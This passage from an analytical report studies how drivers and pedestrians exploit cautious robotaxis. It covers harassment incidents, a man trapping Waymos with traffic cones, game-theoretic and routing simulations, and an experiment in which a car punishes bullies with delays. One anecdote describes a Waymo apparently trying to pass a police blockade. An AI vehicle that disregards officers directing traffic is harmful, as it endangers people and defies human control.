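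Recent cases are harder to count, because people rarely call the police when someone jumps in front of a robotaxi for fun. SFist, a San Francisco news site, treats drunk or angry people obstructing or taunting Waymos as a familiar sight in the city, but gives no count. Such games may matter even if they are rare, because a person who steps in front of a moving robotaxi learns how it responds, which cautious pedestrians never test.

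### Blocking a car to harass the people inside

One night in January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were in a Waymo in San Francisco when a man began punching its windows. He screamed at them for "giving money to a robot". According to SFist's retelling of a New York Times report, this went on for six minutes. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside. Nobody could take the wheel, and the company did not move the car remotely. A crowd gathered, and some onlookers cheered the man on. He became distracted and stepped back, and once the car detected enough room, it drove away before the police arrived.

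Wilkins, in *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers*, explains that Waymo programs its cars to stop when they detect a person close by. When a pedestrian and a car both want to go first at a junction, this rule delays the car by a few seconds, but someone who wants to trap the car can use the same rule to hold it for as long as they are willing to stand there. In the game of chicken, the blocker isn't after V, and he risks C only if the car drives at him, which it won't. A blocker couldn't predict whether a human taxi driver would reverse, edge forward or get out.

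The San Francisco case doesn't establish the headline's claim that protesters have worked out the rule. A man punching a car's window has to stand close to the car, so his position doesn't show whether he knew it wouldn't move. He may have been too angry to think about it.

In Los Angeles, five people on electric bicycles surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer. They banged on the windows, tried the doors and demanded that he open up, but he didn't. These attackers may have wanted his belongings. He told the New York Times that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, because the cameras were recording everything and a frightened driver might have made him hand over his wallet or phone. Fulop drew the opposite conclusion and stopped taking Waymos at night.

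*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) relays the account of a third passenger, Sherman Watson. He was in the front passenger seat late one night in May 2026 when two people attacked his Waymo in San Francisco's Marina district and shattered the windscreen. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger.

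These incidents are serious, and passengers' accounts are good evidence of how the cars behaved but poor evidence of how often people block them. Waymo gives over 26 million rides a year at its present pace, so even a hundred times the three published cases would be a tiny share. Newspapers pick the most frightening stories, and a passenger whose car is blocked for thirty seconds probably tells only friends. Without a count from the operator or the police, we can't tell whether people are blocking Waymos at a higher rate or there are just more Waymos to block.

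### Vandalism and the traffic cones in Denver

People can vandalize a robotaxi without knowing how it drives. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people sprayed graffiti on Waymos and set some on fire, as they could have done to any parked car. In the summer of 2025, prosecutors in San Francisco charged a 45-year-old man with felony vandalism over four attacks on Waymos in the South of Market district. In such cases, vandals single out the cars mostly because of what they stand for and because there is no driver who might object.

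A man in Denver has systematically exploited the way Waymo's cars respond to traffic cones. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, he stops a Waymo by pulling his Toyota Corolla in front of it, then takes cones out of his boot and places them around the Waymo. The software treats cones as marking an area it must not enter, so the car stays where it is while he throws eggs at it. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) reports that Waymo has counted at least 30 episodes and that a company investigator reported seven of them to the police. According to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, the episodes began when the service opened in the city in September.

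Of the reported incidents, this one best illustrates the effect of a shared policy, because what worked on one Waymo then worked on dozens. Anger alone doesn't explain the cones. The man must also have known, or quickly found out, how the software treats them. Human taxi drivers would move the cones or drive over them. His motive is unknown. The Corolla belongs to a fleet that leases cars to Lyft drivers, which led Tangermann to suggest a grudge against driverless competitors, but the police have not identified the man.

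The case also shows that the expected penalty can be small. Denver's prosecutors declined to file charges because they had no evidence of damage, though they are still looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo spent about 2,000 dollars on cleaning, or roughly 67 dollars an episode, and lost the use of the cars in the meantime. In Watson's case, the San Francisco police recorded the attack only as malicious mischief. Barmann reports that the police can't seek a warrant for the car's video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wants to press charges, and that Waymo refused to give Watson the footage. The car's cameras collect excellent evidence, but that evidence doesn't deter people if the company keeps it to itself.

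Authorities attribute 34 incidents, 30 in Denver and four in San Francisco, to just two men. Counting incidents will therefore overestimate how many people are hostile. It will probably underestimate how many drivers go first out of turn, because thousands could do so every day without generating a report.

### Whether conduct changes as a fleet becomes familiar

If people learn as the theory predicts, more of them should push ahead as a yielding fleet becomes familiar. Each field study described here covers a single period, and most took place when driverless vehicles were new to the people involved. No study published in 2026 or earlier appears to have followed the drivers or pedestrians of one city as robotaxis became common. Rahmani and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that data on how human drivers and automated vehicles interact over time, at different fleet shares, "currently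 do not exist at scale".

The open recordings are too small to fill the gap. In the Waymo data, human drivers went first in 40 per cent of their conflicts with the cars at all-way stops. Suppose researchers wanted to detect a rise to 45 per cent over a year. For an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual level of significance, the standard formula gives the number of conflicts needed in each period as

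n = 7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

The data set has 474 contested junctions, spread over six cities, with no dates to compare. Stumpf says Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week. At that rate it must pass through 474 contested junctions very quickly, so Waymo almost certainly has enough data to answer the question.

Even with enough data, a trend in one city could have more than one cause. If human drivers went first less often each year, they might have become more polite, or the cars might have become more assertive, as Waymo's have. Researchers could tell which by comparing cities where the same software arrived at different times. Drivers in Phoenix have had years to get used to Waymos, while drivers in Denver have had a few months. If experience makes people bolder, Phoenix drivers should push in more often than Denver drivers now, and the difference should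 shrink as Denver drivers gain experience. If the difference stayed the same, local driving habits would be a more likely explanation.

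## Models and simulations of a population adapting to a fleet

Researchers use models to study how drivers change as robotaxis become common, because they lack field data. A model can show how far the habit of pushing in would spread if people copied whatever worked best, and how many clashes would follow. The results depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about the game, the fleet and the people.

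### How a choice spreads

Replicator dynamics is a model in which choices that pay better than average become more common. Nobody has to work out a best response, because it is enough that people tend to copy those who are doing well. If x is the share of drivers who push, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(push − wait),

where "push" and "wait" stand for the average payoffs of the two choices. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike, because there are then few people to copy or few left to persuade.

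When all drivers are human, the chance h that the other party holds its ground equals x, so pushing yields (V − xC)/2 more than waiting. With V = 2 and C = 10 again, pushing yields 0.5 more if 10 per cent of drivers push, so it spreads. If half of them push, it yields 1.5 less and declines. The share settles at V/C, or 20 per cent, where both choices yield 0.8 per encounter. Two pushers then meet, and clash, in 4 per cent of encounters. The result is the same whether a fifth of drivers always push or every driver pushes a fifth of the time.

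In some games, the whole population settles on one choice instead of a mixture. *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules* (2009) applies replicator dynamics to two drivers who meet head-on and must each choose left or right. An even split is also an equilibrium in this game, but once slightly more than half of drivers keep right, those who keep right do better, and the majority grows until everyone does it. In chicken, people gain less from pushing as more of them do it, so a population that moves away from the mixture returns to it.

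Some evidence supports modeling pedestrians with the game of chicken. In the experiment with the very slow automated car, Soni and Fox found that people's chance of giving way followed the S-shaped curve that a chicken model predicts.

### A fleet that always waits

Suppose a fleet that always waits makes up a fraction α of traffic, and people can't tell its cars from the others. In this illustrative model, the values for V and C are invented, and only the human drivers adapt.

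Let the fleet replace half the traffic overnight. Human drivers still push 20 per cent of the time, but they now meet another human in only half their encounters, so h falls to 10 per cent. Clashes drop from 4 per cent of all encounters to 1 per cent. Pushing now pays 0.5 more than waiting, however, so it spreads until h is back at V/C:

(1 − α)x = V/C, which gives x = V/(C(1 − α)).

When the fleet makes up half the traffic, x, the share of human drivers who push, is 40 per cent, and clashes are back at 4 per cent. When it makes up 80 per cent, every human driver pushes. Until then, human pushing cancels the fleet's caution completely, because people go on pushing until the risk is as high as it was before. In Di and colleagues' liability model, moral hazard offset only part of the cars' extra care.

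The overall clash rate stays at 4 per cent, but the clashes shift towards human drivers as the fleet grows. A human driver clashes in 4 per cent of their own encounters when there is no fleet, 8 per cent when the fleet makes up half the traffic, and 20 per cent when it makes up 80 per cent. In the model, human drivers are no worse off, because they also win more turns. Their average payoff stays at 0.8, the same as the fleet's.

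If people can recognise the fleet, they can treat its cars differently from other people. Among themselves, they still push 20 per cent of the time. Against a fleet car, pushing earns 2 and waiting earns 1, so everyone comes to push, however small the fleet is. Clashes occur only between humans. When the fleet is half the traffic, a quarter of all encounters are between two humans and 4 per cent of those are clashes, so clashes make up 1 per cent of all encounters. But a fleet car earns 0 against a human and V/2 = 1 against another fleet car, so its average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

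| Fleet share | Humans who push, unmarked fleet | Clashes, unmarked | Clashes, marked | Fleet's payoff, unmarked | Fleet's payoff, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% | 4% | – | – |
| 20% | 25% | 4% | 2.6% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 40% | 4% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 100% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 100% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Marking the fleet makes the road in this model safer because people no longer have to guess who will wait. When the fleet makes up half the traffic, marking also raises the average payoff across all vehicles from 0.8 to 0.95. Human drivers gain more than this, averaging 1.4, while the fleet's passengers do worse because they lose turns. A city that wants fewer crashes and an operator that wants faster rides would therefore disagree about marking. The operator's case against it is strongest while its fleet is small, since a marked fleet making up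 2 per cent of traffic would average only 0.02 per encounter.

The replicator equation shows whether a habit spreads or declines and where it settles, but not how long this takes. That depends on how often people compare results with each other, so the same model could describe a few weeks or twenty years. The equation also treats the fleet's policy as fixed. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses one replicator equation for an automated vehicle and a second for the vehicle it meets, so that each side's choice shifts in response to the other's. It is designed to choose a move for one car at one merge, not to forecast what a city's drivers will do.

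### Payoffs estimated from real lane changes

To avoid inventing payoffs, Chung and colleagues extracted 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 20-second recordings made by Waymo's cars. In each lane change, they studied the active vehicle, which changes lane, and the passive vehicle, which is behind it in the new lane.

A clustering algorithm sorted the manoeuvres in each role into two groups, which the researchers called cooperative and defective. Defective lane-changers crossed faster (in 3.6 seconds on average, against 4.6) and at a sharper angle, and gained speed by doing so. Cooperative passive vehicles slowed down by an average of 5 metres per second, while defective ones sped up. By this measure, Waymo's cars cooperated in 69 per cent of their own lane changes, and human drivers in 58 per cent. In the passive role, Waymo's cars cooperated 33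 per cent of the time, and human drivers 26 per cent.

The next step was to find payoffs that would explain these choices. Chung and colleagues assumed that both drivers size up the situation just before the lane change, using 11 variables such as speeds and gaps, and form an expectation of what the other will do. Each then tends to choose the option that pays more, but makes mistakes. The probability of cooperating is

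p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(U_C − U_D))),

where U_C and U_D are the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting, and λ measures how reliably the driver picks the better one. When λ is zero, the choice is random. Game theorists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. The researchers set the payoff for mutual defection at zero and searched for the other payoffs that made the recorded choices most likely.

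The payoffs are therefore inferred from what drivers did, without measuring the time they saved or the danger they felt. On events not used to estimate it, the model predicted the total number of cooperative choices very well (1,342 against 1,347 for active vehicles), but predicted what a particular pair would do only moderately well.

Chung and colleagues used the payoff table for each event to look for social dilemmas, in which both drivers would do better by cooperating but at least one has a reason not to. The reason may be greed, when defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating, or fear, when defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating. Active vehicles faced a dilemma in about 4 per cent of events and passive vehicles in about 11 per cent. Most were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which combine greed and fear, or Stag Hunts, which involve only fear.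 Chicken, which involves only greed, occurred 4 times for active vehicles and 54 times for passive ones.

The definition of a dilemma partly explains this result, which seems to count against modelling contested encounters as chicken. Chung and colleagues count a situation as a dilemma only if steady cooperation yields more than taking turns at exploiting each other. The game with V and C fails that test because the two players' combined payoff is V whether both wait or one pushes in and the other waits. Their method would have classified it as "no dilemma", so that category may include events in which someone gains by pushing in.

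The study's raw counts show no sign that human drivers exploited Waymos, though the counts are not adjusted for differences in speed or traffic. Human drivers changed lanes defectively in 39 per cent of cases when the vehicle behind was a Waymo and in 43 per cent when it had a human driver. They cooperated 32 per cent of the time when a Waymo changed lanes in front of them and 25 per cent when a human did. The "cooperative" label can mislead, because it includes drivers who brake hard after someone has forced a way in.

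### Why simulated cooperation rises

Chung and colleagues then used the estimated payoffs to simulate a population of 400 vehicles on a grid, some automated and some driven by humans. They gave each vehicle a strategy of always cooperating or always defecting. In every round the computer drew one of the 7,636 situations at random, and each vehicle played it with its neighbours in both roles. Each vehicle could then copy the strategy of a neighbour of its own kind, and was more likely to do so if that neighbour had earned more. At the start, 51 per cent of automated vehicles and 42 per cent of human drivers cooperated.

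Cooperation rose when automated vehicles made up 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the population, and it rose most at 50 per cent. It rose further when vehicles played with more neighbours. In the driver game with V and C, by contrast, a larger fleet never made people more cooperative.

One cause is that the payoffs differ. In the driver game, a driver who waits while another pushes gets nothing, and a fleet that always waits makes pushing safer. In the simulation, cooperation must on balance earn more than defection across the situations drawn, or imitation would not spread it. But these payoffs come from drivers who had little experience of Waymos. If those drivers hadn't yet tried to exploit the cars, the estimates can't measure how much they would have gained by doing so.

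The simulation also doesn't let drivers learn to cut in only on automated cars, the behaviour that matters most with a marked fleet, because a driver who defects does so towards everyone. The automated vehicles are not a fleet in the strict sense either, since some cooperate while others defect and each learns from its neighbours, whereas a company with one policy would change all its cars together.

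Chung and colleagues present their study as a demonstration of a method and warn readers not to draw conclusions about traffic from the results, because the Waymo data contain inaccuracies. They also had no data on encounters between two automated vehicles, and assumed that an automated car gets the same payoffs from another automated car as from a human driver. They included only completed lane changes, which leaves out cases where a passive driver closed the gap and the other driver gave up. Such refusals are what teach people not to push.

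### Choosing a route around a fleet

People can adapt to a fleet without meeting one of its cars at a junction. If a fleet changes its routes, some roads get slower and others faster, and human drivers change their own routes in response. The payoff in this kind of game is travel time, and it involves no bullying.

Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, studied what happens when human drivers minimise their own travel time and automated vehicles try to minimise everyone's. If f is the flow on a road and t(f) the time it takes, a human driver sees a cost of t(f). An altruistic vehicle sees

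t(f) + f·t′(f),

where t′(f) is the delay that one more vehicle causes each of the others. In equilibrium, no driver or vehicle can do better by its own standard by switching routes.

Altruistic vehicles can shorten the average trip. Suppose one road always takes 20 minutes and another takes 20f minutes, where f is the share of traffic on it. Human drivers all choose the second road because it is never slower, so everyone takes 20 minutes. If a fifth of the vehicles are altruistic and move to the first road, those vehicles still take 20 minutes but the others take only 16, so the average falls to 16.8.

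Yi and Wei prove that altruistic vehicles can never increase total travel time when the network is a chain of such choices between parallel roads. If all routes would take equally long on empty roads, the vehicles make no difference. In other networks, a small number of them can increase total travel time, as in the paper's example with six roads. Under its travel-time formulas, a trip takes 13.9 units of time when all drivers are human, while an unused direct road takes 18.3. An altruistic vehicle that switches to the direct road loses 4.4 units. If everyone else kept their routes, this would save them at least 4.9 units in total, so the switch looks worthwhile. But human drivers then change routes to use the space it left, which reduces the saving to slightly less than 4.4 units, so total travel time rises slightly.

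Total travel time therefore rises, by around 0.1 per cent, until altruistic vehicles make up about 5 per cent of traffic. As with the return of clashes in the driver game, this happens because the vehicles choose as if people's behaviour were fixed, while people respond to what the vehicles do. A central controller would not help in this model, because it also treats the human drivers' routes as fixed.

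An operator has more power when it can predict what people will do. In *Social impact of CAVs*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 drivers who chose between two routes every day and learned from their own travel times. After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet replaced some of them. Each morning, the operator predicted how many human drivers would take each route and divided its cars between the routes accordingly.

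A small, selfish fleet sends all its cars down one route, which shortens its own travel time at the human drivers' expense. When the fleet is large, its own cars cause much of the congestion that slows them, so it spreads them out. This benefits both groups, the human drivers more than the fleet. A small fleet could exploit human drivers less when they reliably picked the faster route or when the roads were heavily congested. Here the fleet profits from knowing people's habits, whereas a driver who cuts in on a Waymo profits from knowing how the Waymo will react.

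### Fleets that learn their routes

In other simulations from the same group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, the vehicles start with no information about the network and learn by trial and error. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) uses the street network of Csömör, a small Hungarian town, with 1,200 drivers and three routes for each trip. Human drivers first learned for 1,000 simulated days. Automated vehicles then replaced 377 of them and learned while the remaining humans kept their habits. In the last 2,000 days, both groups learned at the same time.

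The researchers repeated this with six different goals for the vehicles. Vehicles with a selfish goal cut their own travel time by 4.6 per cent and lengthened the human drivers' by 0.7 per cent, mostly by crowding onto the best routes. Vehicles given the goal of delaying humans did so, but delayed themselves much more. They did more harm once the human drivers began to adapt than while the drivers' habits were fixed, so learning doesn't always protect people.

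Fleets that learn their routes can also make trips slower for both human drivers and the fleet. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) used *URB*, a benchmark for routing algorithms, to test four standard learning methods on fleets making up 40 per cent of traffic in two French towns and the German city of Ingolstadt. Human travel times went up in every case. Most of the fleets were also slower than the human drivers they had replaced, and only one method, in the smallest town, was faster in two runs out of three. In all three places, the fleet had shorter travel times when it always took the route that is fastest on empty roads than when it used any of the four learning methods.

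The algorithms have since improved. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, trained a 40 per cent fleet in Ingolstadt that did beat the drivers it replaced, by 3.7 per cent. The remaining human drivers lost 1.7 per cent, which is about four seconds on an average trip of just over four minutes. The researchers then changed what the vehicles were trying to achieve. The new reward for each vehicle was

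−(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to all others),

where β sets how much the others count. To find the delay, they ran each simulated day again without that vehicle and compared everyone else's travel times. With β = 0.1, the human drivers' loss fell to 1.1 per cent.

| Simulation and the vehicles' goal | Fleet's travel time | Human drivers' travel time | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akman and colleagues, Csömör: selfish | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
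| Csömör: shortest time for everyone | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Csömör: delay humans | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |
| Psarou and colleagues, Ingolstadt: selfish | −3.7% | +1.7% | −0.5% |
| Ingolstadt: partly social (β = 0.1) | −3.8% | +1.1% | −0.9% |

The second row shows that a fleet can fail to achieve its goal. The vehicles in Csömör were instructed to shorten everyone's trip but lengthened the average by 7 per cent, because that goal was too hard for them to learn. In Ingolstadt, a small social component (β = 0.1) helped the fleet slightly, but doubling β to 0.2 made the fleet's result 1.3 percentage points worse and improved the human drivers' result by only another 0.1.

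The number of vehicles that share the burden also matters. When Psarou and colleagues gave the social reward only to the tenth of the fleet whose routes affected traffic most, those vehicles were 0.2 per cent slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the selfish rest of the fleet was 4.2 per cent faster. If an operator sold both settings to passengers, few would probably buy the social one.

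None of these simulations can show people exploiting a cautious car. Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular traffic simulators such as SUMO typically move vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trips. The Csömör and Ingolstadt studies both used SUMO. In the routing benchmark, human-driven and automated vehicles follow the same driving rules, so a simulated driver can learn to avoid a crowded street but not to pull out in front of a fleet car. The vehicles in the Csömör study share a goal but not a policy, because each trains its own neural network on its own trips.

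### Generous and strict AI agents

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which the AI agents have fixed strategies and the humans imitate successful players, as in the driver game. They play the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Proposers offer either 50 or 10 per cent, and receivers either insist on 50 per cent or accept any offer. The 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers stay in their roles and copy others in the same role, including AI agents.

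The simulations compared two ways of using AI to make the humans fair, with either AI proposers that always offered half or AI receivers that refused anything less. The strict receivers worked far better. When people paid little attention to differences in payoff, a single strict receiver was enough to make both human groups fair. When people nearly always copied whoever earned more, it took about 58 strict receivers, and generous proposers had no effect, however many there were.

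The payoffs show why. A human receiver who accepts anything gets every generous offer that a strict one gets, plus any low offers. Generous AI proposers therefore never give a human receiver a reason to become strict, and as long as human receivers accept low offers, human proposers have a reason to make them. Strict AI receivers change what proposers earn. A low offer leaves the proposer with 90 per cent if the receiver accepts and nothing otherwise, while a fair offer always leaves 50. If M strict AI receivers join 100 humans who accept anything, a low offer earns on average

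0.9 × 100/(100 + M),

which drops below 0.5 once M passes 80. In the full model 58 are enough, since human receivers can also copy the AI ones and people occasionally switch at random.

Song and colleagues also tried a third kind of agent, a proposer that offers half only to receivers who would refuse a smaller share. About eight of these had the same effect as 58 strict receivers, because they reward people for insisting on fairness. However, their effect depended more on the size of the offers, and they made nearly everyone fair in about half of the parameter settings tested, compared with 88 per cent for combinations of the first two kinds.

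A fleet that yields to everyone is like the generous proposer, and one that refuses to give way when someone pushes is like the strict receiver. The comparison suggests that a fleet won't teach people to be courteous just by yielding to them. But an AI receiver that refuses a bad offer loses only a payoff that doesn't affect its strategy, whereas a car that refuses to give way may hit someone. The third kind of agent would be even harder to build, because the model assumes the agent knows in advance what each person will accept. A car has to guess this from how people move, and Fowler's crosswalk showed how such guesses can go wrong.

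### Which assumptions matter

The table compares the main models by the assumptions that affect their results most.

| Model | What the fleet does | Can people single out fleet vehicles? | Source of the payoffs | Do people adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver game with V and C | Always waits | No if unmarked, yes if marked | Invented | Yes, by imitation |
| Chung and colleagues | Each car copies successful neighbours | No | Inferred from recordings | Yes, by imitation |
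| Yi and Wei | Pursues a fixed altruistic goal | No | Travel-time formulas | Yes, at once |
| Jamróz and colleagues | Replans every day | No | Travel-time formulas | Yes, from experience |
| Akman and colleagues, Csömör | Each car learns | No | Traffic simulator | Only in the last phase |
| Psarou and colleagues | Each car learns, then stops | No | Traffic simulator | No |
| Song and colleagues | Follows a fixed rule | No | Invented | Yes, by imitation |

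Only the marked version of the driver game lets people treat a fleet vehicle differently from a human driver, and its main result, that everyone pushes against even a tiny fleet, depends on this. If people can't single out the fleet, its effect on their habits grows gradually with its share of traffic. A robotaxi company might reach about 2 per cent of traffic in a city, which would raise the share of people who push only from 20 to 20.4 per cent. Real robotaxis are easy to recognise, so the marked version is closer to the present situation, even though its payoffs are invented.

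The percentages depend on the payoffs and on how people weigh them. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models people with prospect theory, in which a loss typically counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If we apply only this weighting to C in the unmarked game, the threshold for pushing falls from 20 per cent to V/(2.25C), or 8.9 per cent. Clashes settle at 0.8 per cent of encounters instead of 4 per cent, and all human drivers push only once the fleet makes up 91 per cent of traffic. Up to that point, human pushing still cancels out the fleet's caution. The weighting changes nothing against a marked fleet, because a driver who is sure the other car will wait risks no loss.

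The route-choice results depend more on whether people adapt. Psarou and colleagues held the human drivers' habits fixed once the fleet arrived, so the 1.7 per cent loss in Ingolstadt is the effect of a learning fleet on people who don't respond. Some of them would presumably find better routes if they could adapt. In Csömör, however, human drivers were still 0.7 per cent slower after 2,000 days of adapting to selfish vehicles, and in the two-route model the outcome for drivers who kept learning depended on the size of the fleet.

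In the driver game, a fleet that learns from its own encounters would keep yielding even when people exploit it. A fleet car that meets a human who always pushes gets 0 if it waits and −4 if it pushes too, so each encounter reinforces waiting. Pushing helps only if people notice and change their habits, and the benefit then goes mostly to other cars in later encounters. A learning algorithm that evaluates each encounter separately will miss that benefit, but a company that sets the policy for the whole fleet can take it into account.

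## How operators change the policy in response

Waymo has changed its whole fleet's driving style, which may have made it harder to push in front of its cars. By late 2025 the company was trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*).

### Waymo's assertive driving

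Ludwick said Waymo made the change because passive cars disrupt traffic. He called it "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", because the city gets so busy. He did not mention bullying, though Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him. A hesitant car holds up the street even when nobody exploits it, so Waymo had enough reason to change the policy even without bullying.

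Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. Traffic law forbids both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymos now do too. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in the cars since May 2024, used to avoid taking them downtown. She once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars alarmingly closely.

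People outside the cars were less pleased. A Waymo began to accelerate as soon as Marc Schreiber had cleared its front end, while he was still in the crosswalk. He guessed that Waymo had made the software more aggressive. Another resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop sign, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

These anecdotes don't show whether h, the chance that a car doesn't yield when someone pushes, has risen. The car in front of Schreiber did yield to him and just left sooner. Cars in a fleet can start leaving sooner without becoming any less likely to brake. That alone would make some pushing harder, because a driver like Rojas, who goes during a Waymo's long pause at a stop sign, loses her chance if the pause gets shorter, but it would make no difference to a pedestrian who steps out in front of a moving car.

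Waymo has a growing incentive to make its cars drive briskly. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF While Another Drives* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, and that the delays from hesitant cars will add up. But brisk driving also has risks. Maxwell describes a November 2026 video in which a Waymo sped past traffic on a San Francisco freeway, came dangerously close to a Highway Patrol car that was trying to break up the traffic, and then appeared to try to pass the patrol cars. The video doesn't show why. The car may have failed to understand what the officers were doing, which would be a different fault from driving too briskly.

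### A punishment that costs time

A company that makes its cars hold their ground will deter people from bullying them only if those people believe they risk a crash. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a safer deterrent, in which a bullied car makes the person who bullied it wait the next time they meet.

The experiment was an online game about a one-lane bridge. A participant drove one car with the arrow keys, and a program drove another from the opposite side. One car always started noticeably closer to the bridge and had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. They counted as bullies if they forced the program's car to back off the bridge when it had the right of way, or kept it from finishing within the 26-second limit.

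For the 18 people in the control group, the car followed the right-of-way rule but always backed off to avoid a collision. For the other 37, it did the same until the participant bullied it, then spent the next round in a punishing mode. It went back to normal if the participant behaved. This strategy is a form of tit for tat in which the car punishes with a delay instead of defecting.

The researchers calculated the punishment by capping what the participant could earn in the round. The program searched for the policy that got its own car across fastest under that cap, assuming the participant would play a best response. The calculation used a simplified version of the game with four positions for each car, and the resulting policy depended on the cap.

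| Cap on the participant's pay | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 12 cents or more | Lets the participant cross first |
| 10 to 12 cents | Crosses first, at full speed |
| Under 10 cents | Crosses first, but waits on the bridge |

Cooper and colleagues set the cap at two cents, which made the car block the bridge for 18 seconds. The table suggests going first was worth about two cents, so a participant who took the car's turn gained about two cents and then lost at least eight. A milder punishment might therefore also have worked, but they tested only this one.

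The car also sounded its horn while someone was bullying it and throughout the punishing round. The researchers had found that without the horn, people did not understand why the car was behaving strangely.

About 15 per cent of participants never bullied the car. Of those who did, 14 of 31 in the punished group did it only once, compared with none of 16 in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0016). The other 17 bullied the car again, though most of the punished group stopped after a few rounds. One person in that group wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round".

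In the control group, people usually took a few rounds to discover that the car would back off, and then tended to exploit this at every opportunity. Only 32 per cent described their own driving as fair, while 91 per cent said the car's was. In the punished group, 73 per cent thought they had driven fairly themselves, and 85 per cent still thought the car had. People evidently didn't resent the punishment much, perhaps because the horn had made the reason clear.

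The experiment can't separate the effects of the horn and the delay, since the control group had neither. The comments suggest that the delay mattered more. Nobody could get hurt, and the participants were playing for money, so they had good reason to work out which behaviour earned the most. The result is good evidence that a predictable delay can deter people who know they will meet the same car in the next round.

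### What a real fleet would need

A driver who cuts off a Waymo will probably meet a different Waymo next time, so the cars would have to recognise the driver and share a record of what happened. Reading number plates would identify the vehicle but not the driver, and couples share cars. Pedestrians have no plates, so a fleet could recognise them only by their faces or a similar trait.

If recognition is unreliable, the punishment has to be harsher. Suppose a driver saves ten seconds by taking a car's turn. If the fleet is certain to recognise the driver at the next encounter, a delay of slightly more than ten seconds outweighs the time saved. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the fleet ever punishes the driver, the delay must be longer than 50 seconds. It would also hold up the car's own passenger and everyone waiting behind, though they had done nothing wrong. The simulated bridge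 had only two cars, so nobody was waiting behind them.

The shared record would also show where and when particular people drove or walked, along with a private company's judgments of how they behaved. A mistake about someone could affect how every car using the record treated them. European and British data protection law sharply restricts using biometric data, such as face scans, to identify people, which would be an obstacle in Munich and London, where Waymo plans to operate.

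Traffic law is another obstacle to punishing people. In the punishing mode, Cooper and colleagues' car drove onto the bridge even when the participant had the right of way, and then stopped there. California's vehicle code forbids driving so slowly that a car impedes normal traffic, except where safety or the law requires it. A company would need an exemption to obstruct people on purpose, and a legislature would have to accept that a private company may punish road users.

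A fleet that doesn't recognise individuals can still respond within a single encounter, by honking or closing the gap sooner. But it must treat everyone alike, so a change meant for people who push also affects people like Schreiber, who was only crossing the street.

### Cameras, police and prosecutors

An operator can also leave punishment to the authorities. By the earlier estimate, a ten-second turn is worth about six cents, and pushing in front of a car that always waits gains half of that on average. If the fine for pushing in were 200 dollars, a chance of about one in 7,000 of having to pay it would cancel the gain. An operator with cameras on every car could raise the risk far above that by routinely reporting people, provided the police acted on the reports.

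Waymo calls the police in serious cases. In July 2026 it stopped one of its cars in San Mateo and alerted officers to two teenagers who were drinking and firing gel beads from it (Ars Technica, *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys*, 2026). In September, San Francisco police detained two young riders after another Waymo pulled over, and found a rifle, marijuana and mace in the car (Police1, *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders carrying ghost gun*, 2026).

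The people in both cases were passengers in a car that the company could stop, and they stayed in it until the police came. A driver who takes a Waymo's turn at a junction is gone within seconds and has usually damaged nothing. Denver's prosecutors declined to charge even the man with the traffic cones, so reports of lost turns seem unlikely to lead to charges. San Francisco's vandalism case shows that prosecutors will act when there is damage, but that does little to discourage drivers who only push in ahead of the cars.

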